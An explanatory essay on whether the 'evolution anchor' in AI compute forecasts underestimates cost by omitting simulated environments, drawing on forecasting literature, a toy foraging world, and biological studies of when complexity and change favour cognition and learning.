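# Environmental complexity, change and range of action as drivers of intelligence, and the cost of simulating them

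## What is the argument, and why does it matter for AI forecasts?

The evolutionary argument for artificial intelligence (AI) is that natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so producing intelligence cannot be so hard that people with computers will never manage it. Some forecasters estimate how much computation evolution used and ask when people will be able to afford that much. The best-known estimate counts the activity of animals' brains but not the world the animals lived in. If intelligence evolves only in a rich world, and simulating one takes a lot of computation, the estimate is too low.

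### The evolutionary argument

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early version of the argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). He pointed out that clever animals had appeared on separate branches of the tree of life, among octopuses and squid as well as among birds and mammals. He compared this with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. The comparison relied on the principle that if nature has built something, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises: that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically and without miracles, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably do it too, before long.

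*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates this reasoning into two arguments. The argument from problem difficulty takes evolution's success as a sign that the problem is tractable, without specifying how engineers will solve it. The argument from evolutionary algorithms relies on engineers using an evolutionary algorithm, a program that makes many variants of a design, tests them, and copies the better ones with small changes. Its premises are that evolution produced human intelligence, that doing so was not extraordinarily hard, and that computers will soon be fast enough to run as much selection as our ancestors went through. Its conclusion is that people will be able to evolve human-level intelligence in software.

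The claim that intelligence was not hard to evolve needs more support than our own case can give, since observers like us exist only on planets where intelligence evolved. The claim about computers is easier to quantify. Computing speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications, performed per second. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of evolving nervous systems in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s. The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10^16. They concluded that even a century of steady hardware improvement would not close the gap, and that the argument depends on engineers searching much more efficiently than nature did, perhaps by as much as a factor of 10^30.

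They also said plainly what the range left out, namely the bodies of the animals and their surroundings.

### The objection

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, built an objection on that omission. Neurons respond to stimuli, and in a simulation the stimuli have to come from somewhere. Sempere's example is AlphaGo, the Go-playing program: running it means computing the network and also keeping track of the board. A simulated evolution would likewise have to compute the state of the world around its brains. In full, the objection goes like this:

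1. Natural selection favours general intelligence only in worlds that are complex, that change, and that leave many actions open.
2. Such worlds cost a great deal of computation to simulate.
3. So a count of brain activity alone understates the cost of rerunning evolution.

Sempere's post is mostly about how much computation it would take to simulate an environment in which intelligence could evolve. Its argument depends on the claim that selection favours intelligence in complex environments, because if a bare environment were enough, simulating it would take very little computation. Moravec held something close to this claim, even though he was defending the evolutionary argument. His *Robots That Rove* argues that mobility helps produce intelligence, and its evidence includes plants, sponges and clams, which stay put and show no sign of becoming intelligent.

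The claim about selection uses the word "only", so one good counterexample would refute it. Most people who find the objection persuasive could accept a weaker claim, that intelligence is much more likely to evolve in a rich world than in a poor one. The conclusion would then be weaker too. A rerun of evolution would not have to simulate a rich world, but it would probably need more tries without one.

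The blogger meanderingmoose reaches the same conclusion by a different argument in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*. The post argues that it makes sense to count the brain's computation over one person's life, because that computation makes the brain more capable. Evolution, however, improves the genome, and what an animal's brain computes matters to that process only through its effect on survival and reproduction. The same is true of what its heart does and of the weather, so on this view there is no justification for counting only the neurons.

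That is right as a description of evolution, but it does not follow that a rerun must simulate everything. Shulman and Bostrom thought it plausible that a good test could measure an organism's competence in far fewer operations than its brain performs in a lifetime. If so, the estimate based on brain computation could be too high even though it omits the environment. Ahuja and Schmidt's 2023 review of criticisms, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, distinguishes what evolution in fact needed to produce human-level intelligence from what people would need to produce it using an evolution-like method and modern tools. Critics tend to switch between these two questions, but forecasts depend on the second.

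Ahuja and Schmidt also cite Jennifer Lin's list of what a rerun would need besides neurons: an environment that mimics the Earth's, a space of possible brain designs to search, and simulated bodies whose senses and limbs connect brains to the environment. Given the state of virtual-reality software, Lin did not expect the environment to delay progress, but thought it could take a significant share of the total computation.

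### What hangs on it

The disputed figure comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It estimates how much computation it would take, with 2020 methods, to train "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra combined six guesses taken from biology. One of the smallest starts from what a single human brain computes between birth and the age of 32. The largest, the evolution anchor, is the computation that animal nervous systems performed from the first neurons to modern humans, which she put at about 10^41 FLOP. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II and was the most expensive training run of 2019, used about 10^23 FLOP, which by Cotra's estimate is less than those nervous systems performed in one second of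 evolution.

Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of about 10%. She put about another 10% on the possibility that even this anchor is too low, in which case she assumed no transformative AI this century. Even if the objection is completely right, and simulating the environment takes so much computation that the anchor is out of reach, this only moves the anchor's 10% to the pessimistic case. The probability that no amount of computation affordable this century is enough then rises from about 10% to about 20%. Sempere arrived at a similar upper limit, suggesting that readers move their forecasts by between 0.1% and 10%, or more if they rely heavily on the anchor.

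Some people did rely on the evolution anchor. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about two in three, partly because by then it should be affordable to do as many computations as all animals in history combined. Ahuja and Schmidt call the anchor a "soft upper bound", and cite a survey in which Cotra's report was the second most common thing people deferred to on AI timelines, behind only "inside view". As Sempere explained, someone who distrusts every extrapolation from current AI may still accept that literally rerunning evolution would have a good chance of working. The bound persuades people whom the rest of the forecast does not, so underestimating it misleads them most.

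Cotra did consider this issue. In assigning a 10% probability to "even more is needed", she assumed that researchers already have the data and environments they need. Elsewhere in the report, she expected that running the AI would take more computation than simulating its environment, though she was less confident about cases where training needs a rich simulated world.

In a conversation that Sempere reports, Misha Yagudin offered a scale for how much the computation needed to simulate the world matters. If it adds 10% to the computation needed for the brains, that is within the model's precision. If it adds as much again, that is concerning; ten times as much is a mistake, and 10^10 times as much is a disaster. As meanderingmoose summarises Cotra's model, better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, and the price of computation halves every two and a half. Together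 these would offset a doubling of computation in about 15 months, a tenfold increase in about four years, and a factor of 10^10 in roughly forty years. Simulators of physics may well improve more slowly than learning algorithms, though, and if only hardware got cheaper, offsetting a factor of 10^10 would take more than eighty years. A world that needs about as much computation as its brains would hardly affect a forecast whose uncertainty already spans many orders of magnitude, so the objection matters only if the world needs many times more.

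The argument matters less for predicting dates than it did in 2022. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, found that Cotra's central date in the 2050s no longer looks plausible, and traced the error mainly to algorithmic progress, which Cotra had put at about 30% a year and which turned out to be about 200%. Dropping the outlying anchors and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. Many forecasts now rest on other evidence as well. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, list expert surveys, prediction markets and trends in measured performance alongside models based on computation, and report that the central estimates from markets and computation-based models fall in the 2030s. The evolution anchor still matters to anyone who expects current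 methods to stall and wants to know how much computation simulating evolution instead would take. The claim about selection also matters because it bears on what any training environment has to contain.

### A toy world

Claims about "complex worlds" are hard to judge in the abstract, so here is a very simple world. A creature walks through a meadow of 10,000 squares. Each square it enters has one berry, red or blue with equal chance, which the creature can eat or leave before walking on. Eating a red berry feeds it and adds a point to its score, while eating a blue one poisons it and subtracts a point.

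The creature is the agent, which takes in information and chooses actions. The environment is everything outside the agent that determines what it senses and what its actions lead to. The colour the creature sees is its observation. Its action space, the set of actions open to it at each moment, contains two actions, eat and leave. With two possible observations and two actions, there are 2^2 = 4 possible rules of behaviour. The best rule, "eat red, leave blue", earns half a point per step on average.

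A programmer could get creatures to follow that rule in two ways. One is to evolve them. The programmer releases a hundred creatures with random rules, lets each live for 1,000 steps, and lets the half with the most points leave two copies each, with an occasional copying error. The test that decides which variants reproduce is called the fitness function. The other way is reinforcement learning, which trains a single agent by rewarding the results of its actions. The agent gets a signal at every step and can adjust its rule berry by berry, whereas evolution uses one score for a whole life. Shulman and Bostrom note that the fitness function typically takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary algorithm. In the meadow, each test of a creature requires simulating both the creature and its surroundings for 1,000 steps.

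If there are eight habitats instead of one, and blue berries are nourishing in some of them, there are 16 combinations of habitat and colour and 2^16 = 65,536 possible rules. But if red berries are nourishing and blue ones are poisonous in every habitat, the old rule still works. A useful definition of environmental complexity therefore counts only the different conditions that call for different behaviour.

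Change over time, or dynamism, can instead make memory useful. If the two colours in the single meadow swap effects every 100 steps, with no outward sign, every fixed rule averages zero. A creature that remembers which colour last poisoned it, and eats the other, loses a little after each swap and then recovers, collecting about 48 of the 50 points available per season. If snow fell whenever the colours swapped, the creature would not need this memory, because it could observe the snow and follow a fixed rule that included "eat blue in snow".

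The last change expands the action space by letting the creature also dig, carry, bury and crack shells, for six actions in all. In the world of eight habitats, this raises the number of possible rules to 6^16, nearly three trillion. But if every action's benefit is immediate, the creature can work out each of the 16 situations separately, and 16 × 6 = 96 trials are enough. Learning is hard when benefits are delayed, as when a berry buried in autumn is useful only in winter, because the creature can't tell how good an action is when it takes it. Adding an action that never helps, such as waving, increases the number of possible rules without giving a clever creature any advantage.

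These changes made the meadow much harder to live in but added very little computation to the simulation. The computer now uses a lookup table with 16 entries instead of two, keeps a counter for the season, and stores a number per square for buried berries.

Supporters of the objection can fairly reply that a person wrote those 16 entries by hand, whereas on Earth physics, chemistry and other animals created the conditions that called for new behaviour, without anyone planning them. A hand-written world may run out of new conditions long before it has produced anything like a human. Developers would then have to pay programmers to keep adding to it, or pay for a simulation detailed enough to generate new conditions by itself.

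### Three things called complexity

The meadow example suggests that the objection uses "complex" in too many senses. The word can refer to the length of the rules that generate a world, the number of operations a computer needs to run it, or how much an agent must know to act well in it. These can vary almost independently.

The length of a world's rules does not determine how much computation it takes to simulate or how hard it is to act well in. Newton's law of gravity fits on one line, but applying it directly to 1,000 bodies means calculating the forces between 499,500 pairs at every step, and a million bodies make about 5 × 10^11 pairs. (Approximate methods need less computation.) Chess also has short rules, and updating the position takes very little computation because a move changes at most four of the 64 squares, yet people spend their lives learning to play it well. Giving every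 square of the meadow its own random decoration would make the full description of the world thousands of lines long, but the computer would still do one look-up per step and the creature would still have only two colours to worry about.

| World | Length of its rules | Operations to run it | What an agent must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow with two berries | Short | Very few | Very little |
| Meadow with random decorations | Long | Very few | Very little |
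| Meadow beside a physically accurate waterfall | Short | Very many | Very little |
| Chess | Short | Very few | A great deal |

Making a simulated environment more realistic does not necessarily make it richer in ways that drive intelligence. Simulating a meadow's waterfall in detail could take an entire supercomputer without making any creature in the meadow more intelligent.

The objection holds only if environments that require an agent to know more, and so are claimed to select for intelligence, also take more operations to simulate, at least at the level of richness that general intelligence needs. The definitions don't guarantee this, and Shulman and Bostrom expect otherwise. They argue that an artificial environment quite unlike our ancestors' could select for reasoning more efficiently than a copy of nature would. Even if the two do rise together, the objection also requires that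 simulating the world take a lot of computation compared with simulating the brains in it. The evolution anchor already includes about 10^25 FLOP for every second of evolutionary time, so a world could take an enormous amount of computation by ordinary standards and still add very little to the total.

### What counts as intelligence

Chess also shows why the objection is about *general* intelligence. Chess programs beat every human player, but Shulman and Bostrom observed that the programs' algorithms do not carry over easily to other tasks. A world can require a lot of knowledge and still reward only a narrow skill.

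A workable definition of intelligence is the ability to find actions that serve a goal across many conditions, including conditions that neither the agent nor its ancestors have met. Intelligence in this sense comes in degrees, and both crows and software can have it. Forecasters usually try to predict something more specific. Shulman and Bostrom consider systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, while Sarma and colleagues define artificial general intelligence mainly as the ability to do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

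Nobody measures any of these directly. Biologists often use brain size, but Moravec's 1976 essay already showed how it can mislead. Elephants, he reported, have brains about five times the size of ours, and sperm whales have the largest of all. Crows and ravens have small brains because flight limits their weight, yet they can tell groups of up to seven things apart at a glance, while people manage three or four. AI researchers use task scores, which can also mislead. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, and that test questions leak into training data, so a high score can reflect memory. Brain size and task scores are both evidence about intelligence, but a result that rests on only one of them deserves some suspicion.

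The definition does create a problem for the objection. If intelligence is the ability to cope with many conditions, it is nearly a truism that selection favours it only where there are many conditions to cope with. A creature in the two-berry meadow would gain nothing from a better brain, which would use more energy. But the claim that a lineage able to cope with conditions it has met will also cope with new ones is not a truism. Selection could fill a rich world with specialists, each with a long list of fixed responses, and never produce anything that reasons.

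## Why would a complex environment favour intelligence?

The idea that complex worlds select for intelligence has its fullest defence in the philosophy of biology. Peter Godfrey-Smith (1996) called it the environmental complexity thesis in *Naturalism and teleology*, the opening chapter of *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature*. The thesis is that the function of cognition is to let an agent deal with environmental complexity. A trait's function here is the effect that explains why the trait exists, usually because selection favoured it. Complexity means variety, or having many different states. Cognition covers perception, memory, internal representation and decision-making, although Seth, in *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis*, complained that Godfrey-Smith also uses "cognition" in several other senses.

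Seth also points out that the thesis treats environmental complexity as necessary for cognition, but not necessarily sufficient. The objection to the evolution anchor likewise depends on environmental complexity being necessary for general intelligence.

### Spencer, Dewey and the mix of order and disorder

In *Spencer's version* (1996), Godfrey-Smith cautiously credits the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer with being the first to build a theory of mind around the thesis, before it had its name. Spencer believed that everything evolves from uniformity towards variety, and that living things keep adjusting their internal relations to external ones. On Godfrey-Smith's reading, this makes an organism something like a print of its surroundings, so a more varied environment produces a more varied organism.

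Godfrey-Smith prefers the version he finds in the American philosopher John Dewey, who held that thinking responds to trouble and changes the situation that caused it. *Dewey's version* (1996) stresses that real environments are partly stable and partly unpredictable. An agent would have nothing to find out in a perfectly regular world and could not use anything it learned in a perfectly irregular one.

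Seth quotes Godfrey-Smith's two requirements for a complex environment to favour intelligence. The conditions that affect the organism's welfare must vary, and their relation to what the organism can observe must stay stable. The two-berry meadow meets both, because some berries are poisonous and their colour shows which. If colour had nothing to do with poison, the meadow would be just as varied, but a brain would be useless there.

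The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby proposed a related principle in 1956, the law of requisite variety. Under this law, an agent can limit the variety in what happens to it only by varying its responses. A refrigerator stays at one temperature through a hot day because its thermostat keeps adjusting the motor. Seth describes a test by Fletcher, Zwick and Bedau, who evolved agents on a grid and varied the distribution of food. The variety of the agents' responses came to approach the variety of the surroundings they could sense. This is good evidence for the thesis in a small world, but the agents evolved only a lookup table of about the right size.

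### When does it pay to look?

Sensing uses resources, and an organism can often manage without it. A poisonous animal, for example, doesn't need to know whether a predator is near. In *Adaptive plasticity* (1996), Godfrey-Smith asks when an organism with imperfect information should act on it, and when it should do the same thing regardless. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths answered a version of this question in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (2024), using signal detection theory, the mathematics of deciding whether a noisy cue means anything.

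Their running example is a jellyfish that can flee or stay put. A predator is present with probability p. There are four possible outcomes, each with a payoff in lifetime fitness:

| | Predator present | Predator absent |
|---|---|---|
| Flee | vh (hit) | vf (false alarm) |
| Stay | vm (miss) | vc (correct rejection) |

Fleeing is better when there is a predator (vh > vm) and staying is better when there isn't (vc > vf). The jellyfish feels a touch cue whose strength varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. The average strength is y when a predator is there and 0 when one isn't, so y, which Turner and colleagues call discrimination, measures how good the sensor is. Each unit of y lowers fitness by k, because sensory tissue uses energy. The jellyfish flees if the cue is stronger than a threshold t. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z; for example, Φ(0)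 = 0.5.

Suppose the rest of the population has no sensors and always flees. A mutant with a sensor does differently only when it stays put. With no predator about, it stays with probability Φ(t) and gains vc − vf over the others. With a predator about, it stays with probability Φ(t − y) and loses vh − vm. It also pays ky for the sensor. It therefore does better than the others if

(vc − vf)(1 − p)Φ(t) − (vh − vm)pΦ(t − y) > ky.

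Dividing both sides by (vh − vm)p leaves two combined quantities:

- γ = (vc − vf)(1 − p) / ((vh − vm)p), the stakes of false alarms relative to the stakes of misses. Turner and colleagues call γ complexity and 1 − γ regularity. It lies between 0 and 1, because they assume that always fleeing beats always staying.
- κ = k / ((vh − vm)p), the price of the sensor on the same scale.

The threshold is easier to interpret when measured from the midpoint between the two average cues, so let x = t − y/2. This is the animal's bias. At x = 0 it is impartial, and at negative x it is "gullible", fleeing on weak evidence. Substituting gives the condition for information users to invade:

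γΦ(x + y/2) − Φ(x − y/2) > κy.

Suppose a predator is near a quarter of the time and a miss lowers fitness by 10 units. If a false alarm lowers fitness by 3 units, γ = (3 × 0.75)/(10 × 0.25) = 0.9. If a false alarm lowers fitness by only 1 unit, γ = 0.3. With a poor sensor (y = 1) and no bias, the left-hand side at γ = 0.9 is 0.9 × 0.69 − 0.31 ≈ 0.31, so the mutant spreads if κ is below that. At γ = 0.3 the left-hand side is negative, so the mutant does not spread even if κ = 0.

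| Complexity γ | Bias x | Discrimination y | False alarms, when no predator is there | Misses, when one is | Invades if κ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 31% | 31% | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 31% | 31% | never |
| 0.3 | −1 | 1 | 69% | 7% | 0.026 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 3 | 7% | 7% | 0.071 |

In the third row, the jellyfish has the same poor sensor but flees at the slightest touch. It is wrong about 54% of the time, against 31% for the impartial mutant, yet it can invade where the impartial one can't, because it makes few fatal mistakes. However, it can spread only if the sensor reduces its fitness by no more than a twelfth of the loss the impartial mutant could withstand at γ = 0.9.

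In this model, a suitable bias makes up for a bad sensor. Earlier theory held that cognition could get started only where cues were already reliable, which is a problem because the first sensors were presumably bad. If sensors required no resources, some threshold would be beneficial at any γ above zero. The benefit shrinks as γ falls, and at some point it no longer outweighs the resources a sensor requires.

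### How regularity can help

A regular world makes it harder for cognition to start evolving, but it can lead existing cognition to improve. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the penalty is 10 units for a false alarm and 35 for a miss, and predators are present a quarter of the time, so γ is about 0.86. If the predators become deadlier and the penalty for a miss rises to 70, γ falls to 0.43. An impartial population with y = 1 now does worse than animals that always flee, and it loses its sensors. A population that had already reached y = 3 still does better by using its sensors. Selection then improves them further, because errors now do more harm overall, and also makes the population more inclined to flee.

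Turner and colleagues suggest that mosquitoes specialised on humans went through something like this. These mosquitoes are good at detecting human odour and strongly disposed to attack once they smell it. The same environmental change can thus build up cognition in one lineage and remove it from another, depending on what each had before. In a simulated rerun of evolution, the order in which problems arise may therefore matter as well as their number.

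The model leaves out learning and treats a single decision with two possible states, so its "complexity" measures how evenly the stakes are divided between the two possible mistakes, not how many different conditions call for different behaviour. The meadow takes little compute to simulate, yet it has the maximum complexity (γ = 1) because its two colours are equally common and the two mistakes are equally harmful. The theory therefore supports the claim that selection favours cognition only where different situations call for different actions, but meeting that condition does not by itself make a simulation require a lot of compute.

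### Is the mind for this at all?

The title of Sober's *Is the Mind an Adaptation for Coping with Environmental Complexity?* (1997) raises a more basic doubt. One reason to answer no is that the mind may have evolved in response to something else. A reviewer for Times Higher Education thought Godfrey-Smith had neglected the view that primate brains grew to handle social life. Defenders of the thesis can reply that other animals are part of an animal's environment, so social life is a kind of environmental complexity. That reply saves the thesis but makes it less informative, since almost any outside pressure would then count in its favour.

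The environment also seems to explain too little by itself. An oak and a squirrel live in the same changing wood, but only the squirrel has a brain. Seth reports that Godfrey-Smith answered this sort of worry by conceding that an organism helps determine which patterns in its surroundings are relevant to it. But he bet that those patterns would then explain other things about the organism.

Even relevant complexity does not always require a complicated mind. Seth repeats Herbert Simon's example of an ant on a beach, whose path around clumps of sand looks intricate but comes from one simple rule for avoiding obstacles. Seth also describes an experiment in which Harvey, Husbands and Cliff let robots evolve their own sensors for telling triangles from squares. The sensors that evolved made the task trivial. Selection favours the simplest solution available, so adding complexity to a simulated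 world may produce better-adapted sensors rather than intelligence.

### Bodies first

Keijzer and Arnellos (2017), in *The animal sensorimotor organization*, argue that the thesis assumes an animal that can already sense and act on things much larger than a cell, and that such animals need explaining too. By one count they cite, many-celled life arose independently at least 13 times, but only the animal lineage produced fast, free-moving bodies.

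They propose that early nervous systems coordinated the body. To squirt water out of a balloon-shaped body, an animal has to contract a large part of it at once while controlling the opening. Cells joined in a contracting sheet sense one another's pull, so the sheet responds both to its own movements and to anything that presses on it, which gives the animal a sense of touch almost as a by-product. Sponges come close to this arrangement. They contract to expel sediment, but they have no nerve cells, and a signal can take half an hour to an hour to cross the animal. Jellyfish have muscles and nerves and contract fast enough to swim. All this could have happened in a fairly uniform environment, with large pieces of food available to any body able to handle them.

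Keijzer and Arnellos call their account preliminary, and they accept that a defender of the complexity thesis could treat eating large food as itself an environmental challenge. The two views are also compatible, since coordination could explain how animals got bodies that can act, and complexity could explain how selection later shaped those bodies. In a 2017 reply to several critics, Godfrey-Smith still saw value in the thesis, but thought he had been wrong to place it on one side of a general contest between external and internal explanations. If Keijzer and Arnellos are right, a rerun that began before nervous systems would have to simulate soft, contracting bodies in some detail but could keep the environment simple, while a rerun that began with a working body could skip that stage.

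### Organisms that make their own complexity

Bedau (1996), in *The Extent to which Organisms Construct their Environments*, objected that Godfrey-Smith's model of flexible behaviour has each organism face a fixed environment alone. Real organisms constantly change one another's surroundings, even when they seem unable to. Bedau imagines agents on a grid where the food never moves and grows back as soon as an agent eats it. The agents can't see or touch each other. But only one agent fits on a square, so each move changes where its neighbours can feed and therefore where they go, which in turn changes the first agent's own prospects.

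This is more an amendment than a refutation, since agents in Bedau's world still face varied conditions and still gain by responding to them. But it weakens the link between how rich a world is and how much computation it takes to simulate. The extra conditions in Bedau's grid come from the other agents, whose brains a simulated evolution would have to compute anyway, so nobody has to write those conditions in or simulate detailed physics to produce them. It is unclear whether conditions of this kind ever add up to a demand for reasoning, and blocked squares seem unlikely to.

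### What bacteria did with complexity

Bacteria allow a larger test, because their many species live in habitats that differ greatly in how much they vary. Lyon (2015), in *The cognitive cell*, argues that bacteria have cognition in a broad sense, and lists eight capacities that include memory, learning, anticipation and communication. Lyon (2017), in *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition*, presents bacteria as evidence for Godfrey-Smith's thesis. Signalling proteins detect conditions and pass the information on, and microbiologists already treat the number of these proteins in a genome as a sign of how complex the organism's ecology is.

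Galperin (2005), in *A census of membrane-bound and intracellular signal transduction proteins in bacteria*, surveyed 167 genomes and found simple signalling in parasites and other microbes from stable habitats, and sophisticated signalling in those that live in the open environment. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary Principles of Bacterial Signaling Capacity and Complexity*, followed one group, the Campylobacterota, as its lineages spread from deep-sea vents into many habitats and then, in some cases, into animal hosts. Specialists at the vents and in hosts have about ten or fewer histidine kinases, a common type of sensor protein, while free-living generalists have up to 79. The lineages that settled in hosts lost signalling systems their ancestors had, as one would expect if maintaining sensors takes resources.

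Genome size complicates the comparison. Galperin found that the number of signalling proteins increases roughly as the square of genome size, and the genomes in the group Mo and colleagues studied range from 1.4 to about 3.5 million bases, so size alone could account for perhaps a sixfold difference. But size doesn't account for everything. One generalist, *Sulfurimonas gotlandica*, has 137 enzymes for making and breaking down a particular signalling molecule, while other species in its genus have 30 to 40, even though its genome is not much bigger than theirs.

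Complexity does seem to select for more signalling, but it is much less clear that it selects for anything like general intelligence. Lyon (2017) warns that protein counts are not always a reliable guide to complex behaviour. Mo and colleagues found that generalists often gained whole sensing pathways from other species and rarely mixed their parts, which looks more like adding to a list of responses than learning to reason. Processing also grew somewhat. In *S. gotlandica*, 45% of the histidine kinases depart from the simple pairing of one sensor with one response, and many can take part in branched or multi-step pathways. Still, single-celled life has had about 3.5 billion years, much of it in very changeable places, and has not produced a general reasoner. Environmental complexity was not enough, perhaps because one cell has no room for the machinery.

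### From some cognition to human-level intelligence

The philosopher Daniel Dennett ranked creatures by how they find good behaviour. Darwinian creatures adapt only through mutation and selection, Skinnerian ones also learn by trial and error, Popperian ones test actions in their heads before trying them, and Gregorian ones borrow what others have discovered, above all through language. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) added creatures that learn that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that the bell predicted food. He also examined which animals have each of these abilities.

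Learning to predict is very common. A nematode worm with 302 neurons can do it, and the ability may be 600 million years old. Learning from the results of one's own actions is less widespread. Researchers have reported it in bees, crabs and some molluscs, but not in any worm, and it probably evolved several times. Some of these gaps may only reflect missing experiments, and some biologists doubt that the two kinds of learning can be cleanly separated. But if the survey is even roughly right, some lineages evolved the second kind of learning while others, after hundreds of millions of years in the same seas and soils, still have only the first. *The Evolution of the Human Mind*, an essay in the *Rutherford Journal*, concludes more generally that almost every species that has ever lived was well adapted without being highly intelligent, and that evolutionary theory predicts no trend towards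 greater intelligence.

Turner and colleagues' model gives one reason why lineages might stop improving. Each improvement in a sensor removes fewer errors than the one before, so selection settles on a finite best value of y. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful and the stakes are ten times the burden of a unit of discrimination, the best y is about 3.3. Raising the stakes a hundredfold only increases it to about 6.9. Making the same decisions more important therefore does little to favour a better brain. To improve much further, a lineage would have to keep facing new kinds of decision that its existing equipment handles badly. The model includes only one decision, so it can't show how rich a world would have to be to provide them.

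## When does a changing environment favour learning?

Change creates new kinds of decision, so the objection to the evolution anchor lists it alongside complexity. But many organisms survive change with little or no learning. Trees drop their leaves, bacteria mutate, and weeds scatter thousands of seeds, a few of which land where they can grow. As Dewey recognised, learning is useless when change has no pattern.

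### Regular within a life, different between lives

In 1991 the biologist David Stephens distinguished two kinds of environmental change: change within an animal's lifetime, which affects how well its past predicts its future, and change between generations, which affects how well its ancestors' lives predict its own. *On the Evolution of Learning* summarises his conclusion that learning is advantageous where events change between generations but are regular within one.

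Suppose each creature in the meadow from the first section meets 100 berries in its life, scored as before. One creature has an instinct to eat red berries and leave blue ones. Another starts life with no rule, learns which colour is good by eating its first berry, and from then on eats only that colour. Its learning equipment uses 5 points' worth of food over its life.

| Which colour is nourishing? | Instinct, average score | Learner, average score |
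|---|---|---|
| Always red | 50 | 44.5 |
| Drawn at random for each generation, then fixed for life | 0 (either 50 or −50) | 44.5 |
| Drawn at random for every berry | 0 | −5 |

Learning wins easily in the second meadow but loses in the other two. In the first, the learner loses 5.5 points discovering what the other creature knew from birth. In the third, it spends energy maintaining the ability to learn when there is nothing it can learn. *The forces at hand (2026)* proves the first row's result for a more general model, in which the best set of traits occasionally shifts between generations. In that model, the benefit of being able to adjust is proportional to the rate of those shifts, so it is zero in a static world.

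Learning can still help when the environment changes within a lifetime. The creature that remembered its last poisoning did well when the colours swapped every 100 steps, because it lost only about two points per swap, one from eating poison and one from ignoring good berries until then. If the colours swap every ten steps, it keeps 3 of the 5 points available between swaps, and if they swap every four steps, it keeps almost nothing.

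How predictable a world is also depends on how quickly its inhabitants can adjust to it. *Environmental change and the rate of phenotypic plasticity* makes this point about plasticity, the ability of one genotype to produce different traits or behaviour in different conditions. An animal that needs a fortnight to grow a thicker coat can't respond in time to a three-day cold spell, but an animal that can walk to a cave in an hour can. Animals that adjust faster can use more of the world's regularities, so a simulated world can become richer for its inhabitants without any change to its code.

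### Many situations instead of change

Learning can be favoured even when the environment doesn't change between generations. Dridi and Lehmann (2015), in *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*, modelled a world that stays the same from one generation to the next but contains too many situations for an animal to know them all from birth. The animal has m memory slots. It can fill a slot with an inborn response, which is always correct, or leave it open for learned responses, which are worse and which it soon forgets. The animal faces a block of Nb of the world's Ns situations at a time, and at each step it moves to a new random block with probability γ.

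In a population that has filled every slot with inborn responses, a mutant with one open slot spreads if

P × (Ns − m + 1) × (πL − πU) > πC − πU, where P = γ/Ns + (1 − γ)/Nb.

Here πC is the payoff for a correct response, πL for a learned one and πU for a guess. P is the chance of meeting the same situation twice in a row, the only kind of repetition that is useful with a single open slot. The left-hand side is the mutant's gain across all the situations for which it has no inborn response, and the right-hand side relates to the one inborn response it gave up.

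With 20 slots, payoffs of 10, 5.5 and 1, blocks of ten situations, and γ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 9. The left-hand side is about 4.8 in a world of 30 situations, so learning fails, and about 420 in a world of 1,000, so learning succeeds. A larger world helps only if its situations arrive in small blocks. If the 1,000 situations arrive in random order, the left-hand side drops to 4.4 and learning fails again.

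The result depends on the assumption that inborn and learned responses compete for the same slots. If a genome could store a thousand correct responses without taking slots from learned ones, selection would favour instinct here too. Real animals must face some such limit, but it is unclear how tight it is. If Dridi and Lehmann are right, a large static world that animals explore gradually could favour learning in a simulation just as a changing one does.

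### Flies in worlds of different reliability

Stephens later tested his ideas on living animals with Aimee Dunlap, and they published the first results in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2009). Dunlap's doctoral thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), describes how she kept fruit flies for 30 generations in environments that differed in how fixed the best action was and how reliably a fly's experience indicated that action.

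The reasoning behind the design depends on two probabilities. Suppose one of two foods is the better choice in 90% of generations, while a fly's own experience correctly identifies the better food 70% of the time. A fly with an inborn preference for the usually better food will then be right more often than one that relies on experience. If each food is better in half of all generations, an inborn preference is right only 50% of the time and experience is still right 70% of the time, so learning does better. If experience is also right only 50% of the time, learning has no advantage, however much the world changes.

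The flies evolved as this reasoning suggests. The combination of fixity and reliability determined where learning evolved and where it did not.

A second experiment tested which cues the flies would evolve to learn about. Rats readily link a taste, but not a light, with later illness, and biologists had long suspected that such biases reflect how reliable each kind of cue was in the past. Dunlap-Lehtilä varied the reliability of smells and colours separately. After 40 generations, flies learned better about smell than colour if smells had been reliable in their environment, and better about colour if colours had been.

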